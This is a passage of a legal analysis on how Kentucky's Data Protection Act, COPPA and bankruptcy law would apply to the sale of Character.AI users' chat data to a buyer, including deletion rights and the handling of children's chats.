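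Walsh's opinion does not bind the Delaware court. His ruling that state law still applies has firmer support there than the rest of his opinion, because he relied partly on *Integrated Solutions v. Service Support Specialties*, a 1997 decision of the appeals court that covers Delaware. That court held that a bankruptcy trustee could not sell a legal claim that state law made untransferable.

But his approach to privacy policies would hurt the states. A chatbot's promise to a user of a "safe, confidential space" was not the company's formal policy, so it would not trigger section 363(b)(1).

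### Does the Data Protection Act count the transfer as a sale?

The Data Protection Act defines a sale as an exchange of personal data for money, but it excludes transfers made as part of a merger, acquisition, bankruptcy or similar transaction in which another business takes control of all or part of the company's assets. The transfer to Smirks and Pangs fits that description, so Kentuckians cannot stop it by opting out of data sales.

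Many states have a similar exclusion. Lawyers at Alston & Bird wrote during the 23andMe case that the exclusion applies if the buyer takes the data under the seller's privacy terms, according to Privacy Daily's *23andMe Seeks Appointment of Data Representative in Bankruptcy Sale* (2025). Kentucky's definition lacks that condition, so it is more favourable to Smirks and Pangs.

The exclusion would fit Disney's purchase less well if the licence gave Disney access to personal data, because a non-exclusive licence lets Disney use certain assets without taking control of them. Jones reported that the company was offering training datasets, models and chats for sale or licence, so it matters exactly what Disney's licence covers.

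The exclusion also applies only to the definition of a sale. Giving the chats to another company is still disclosure, which the Act treats as processing. If an adult user told a character about her asthma diagnosis, the company would ordinarily need her consent to disclose that message.

The company could answer that the transfer provides a service the user requested, because she wants her account to keep working. That argument is reasonable for someone who uses Character.AI every day, but much less convincing for someone who left in 2023 and has forgotten her account exists. The company could also argue that if legislators had wanted the consent rule to block bankruptcy transfers, they would not have excluded those transfers from the rules on sales.

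Kentucky has the better argument on the wording, since legislators put the exclusion in one definition and did not repeat it in the consent rule. But Walsh declined to read Kentucky's genetic privacy law so literally that it disrupted an ordinary change of ownership. A judge who took the same view might let the chats go to the buyer and rely on the buyer's duties afterwards.

### What would the buyer owe Kentucky users?

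Smirks and Pangs would become a controller once it began deciding why and how to process the chats. It would also probably exceed the threshold of 100,000 consumers for the Act to apply. Kentucky's share of the 19.5 million US accounts that don't declare an age under 18 would be about 263,000, although some people have more than one account.

As the states correctly say, the November contract does not require the buyer to honour deletion requests, but the Act does for Kentuckians. The court can protect the buyer from claims about what Character Technologies did before the sale, but that protection would not cover the buyer's own violations afterwards. Walsh made the same point about TTAM, which remained subject to state privacy laws after buying 23andMe.

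The Act requires consent for incompatible purposes, which could also preserve some of the old privacy policy's limits. If Smirks and Pangs wanted to use old chats for something that policy never mentioned, such as setting insurance prices, it would need users' consent even if the sale contract allowed any use. The rule would do little to prevent training on the chats, which the policy already allows.

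Users can also ask Character Technologies to delete their data before the sale, but they may not get an answer in time. The Act gives the company 45 days to respond, so a Kentuckian who made a request on 2 December, the day the company named the buyer, might wait until 16 January, more than two weeks after the planned closing date.

If the buyer received a known child's chats, COPPA would require it either to obtain verifiable parental consent before using them or to delete them. Kentucky alleges that the company never obtained parents' consent, so the buyer could not rely on an earlier agreement. For a 15-year-old's sensitive messages, the buyer would need only the teenager's own consent.

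### The children's chats that stay behind

If minors' accounts were left out of the sale, Character Technologies would still hold their chats. Federal law would require it to follow state law while managing its property in bankruptcy (28 U.S.C. § 959(b)). It would still have to keep the data secure and comply with COPPA for users it knows are children, but it might soon have few employees and little money to do so.

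Immediate deletion would destroy some records that Kentucky needs as evidence, such as declared ages and training logs. The Act lets a business keep data to prepare or defend legal claims. A court could therefore order the company to limit access to people working on the lawsuits, set aside money to secure the records, and delete them when the cases end.

The sale would also change what Kentucky can achieve with Count III. An injunction against Character Technologies could govern the children's chats it still held, but the company would no longer run the chatbot or control the models. To restrict what Smirks and Pangs does with Kentuckians' data, the state would probably have to add that company to the lawsuit or sue it separately. Before bringing a Data Protection Act claim against the new owner, the state would have to give it a separate 30 days' notice.
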